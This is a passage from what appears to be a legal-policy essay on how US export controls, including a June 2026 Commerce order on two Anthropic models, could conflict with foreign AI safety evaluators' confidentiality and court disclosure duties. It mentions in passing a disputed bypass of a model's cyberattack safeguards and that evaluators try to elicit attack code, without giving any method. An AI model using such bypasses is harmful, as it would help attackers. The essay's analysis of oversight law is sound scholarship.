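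An accounting network can avoid this conflict by giving AI work to a consulting company that is not a licensed auditor. This would probably remove the criminal duty of secrecy, though a general offence such as France's might still apply. It would also remove the professional discipline and state supervision that make accounting firms attractive. The EU's Digital Services Act takes a better approach by stating the auditor's duty of confidentiality and its limits together. EU legislators could do the same for AI audits in every member state at once. This would not protect a Belgian firm that obeyed an American court unless they also added a legal route for disclosure to foreign authorities.

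### Export controls as a bar on disclosure

American export controls are the more serious way the conflict could grow, because they would apply to evaluators of any profession and the developer could not waive them.

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence for any export of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

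The government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the administration's side said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, while Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain "trusted partners" for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on release protocols and to inform it of malicious activity.

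Before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test Fable's safeguards. While the order lasted, it would have stopped British evaluators, and foreign staff at American evaluators, from repeating those tests. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also covered cyber defenders from partner countries. Anthropic described the partners exempted on 26 June as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, so they probably did not include safety evaluators.

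#### What a foreign evaluator may see

Suppose a British researcher from a London evaluator visits an American developer's office. Under *§ 734.15 Release*, a rule from BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code is a "release", and so is telling them about that technology or code. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats a release inside the United States as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer who explains a training method to the researcher in San Francisco may have exported it to Britain. If the researcher takes notes home, that is an ordinary export, and sending them on to Brussels is a re-export, which the same regulations control.

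Until June, merely using the model was treated differently. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software without a transfer of technology or source code is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer from a model as a release of the model, because the user never sees its weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting many of its answers. But the rules do not treat the release of compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

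Congress has not settled whether export controls apply to remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill to extend them to it, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a rule of 19 November that controls remote access to large amounts of computing power for customers linked to China and certain other countries. The rule is not aimed at a British evaluator's use of an American model.

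A release needs a licence only if the controls cover that information for that country. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have put the weights of advanced models on the control list. The Trump administration declined to enforce it, and Jones Day notes that the November rule removes the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing framework. A British evaluator therefore probably needs no licence for most of the information it sees today.

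Export controls may restrict an AI safety audit's most important results. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that a model's outputs can themselves be controlled technology, depending on the transaction. Evaluators try to make models produce dangerous material, such as working attack code. If a test succeeds, the audit file could contain material that the evaluator may not send abroad, even if the rest is harmless.

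#### When the conflict would arise

Export controls can stop an evaluator from receiving information, leaving it, like the factory auditors in China, with nothing to disclose. A conflict arises only if the evaluator already holds controlled material when a foreign authority demands it.

An English court hearing a claim against an AI developer could order a London evaluator to produce notes that contain controlled attack code. American law may forbid the evaluator to hand them over without a licence, even if the developer consents, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Complying with one country's law would not excuse a breach of the other's, because BIS's *§ 734.12 Effect on foreign laws and regulations* provides that anyone who complies with foreign law must still comply with American law, and the reverse. The conflict would therefore last until the US Commerce Department granted a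 licence.

English courts usually compromise by limiting disclosure to a confidentiality ring, but that would not fully solve this, because the ring's members would themselves be foreign persons. In the Standard Chartered case, the Court of Appeal ordered disclosure to such a ring even though some of that disclosure was a crime under American law, so an English judge might well do the same here.

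The June letter was narrower than this example in that Commerce addressed it to Anthropic, so it arguably did not bind an evaluator that had finished its tests and kept its notes. The letter's legal basis was also uncertain. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have it set aside, and the government withdrew the controls a week later.

The US government has also restricted foreign evaluators without any published rule. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the UK's AI Security Institute its usual early access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* gives no confirmed reason. When OpenAI and Anthropic released further models on 22 September, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a Politico report that the White House had asked them not to share the models with the institute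 until American authorities had tested them. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, the White House reversed this after lobbying by Britain's AI minister.

An informal request of this kind is not a law, so an evaluator could not cite it to a foreign court as a prohibition. Even a real prohibition might be hard to prove, because courts usually require the party that relies on foreign law to prove what it forbids, and the evaluator may never have seen the letter that imposes it. "Is informed" letters like Anthropic's are confidential, although Bloomberg published that one four days after Anthropic received it. Semafor reports that American officials have told technology companies that they will not publish the framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models.

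Commerce could remove most of this conflict by publishing a licence exception that covers approved evaluators and lets them pass controlled material in confidence to courts and regulators in named countries. The exemption of 26 June shows that Commerce can exempt particular organisations together with their foreign staff. Approval would probably involve vetting, and Just Security notes that a June presidential memorandum already lists help with "personnel vetting" among the ways agencies may support AI companies. Foreign regulators would have to agree to use the material only for oversight, as the PCAOB does with European audit papers. European governments would probably want the same access to the files of evaluators that work for American agencies.
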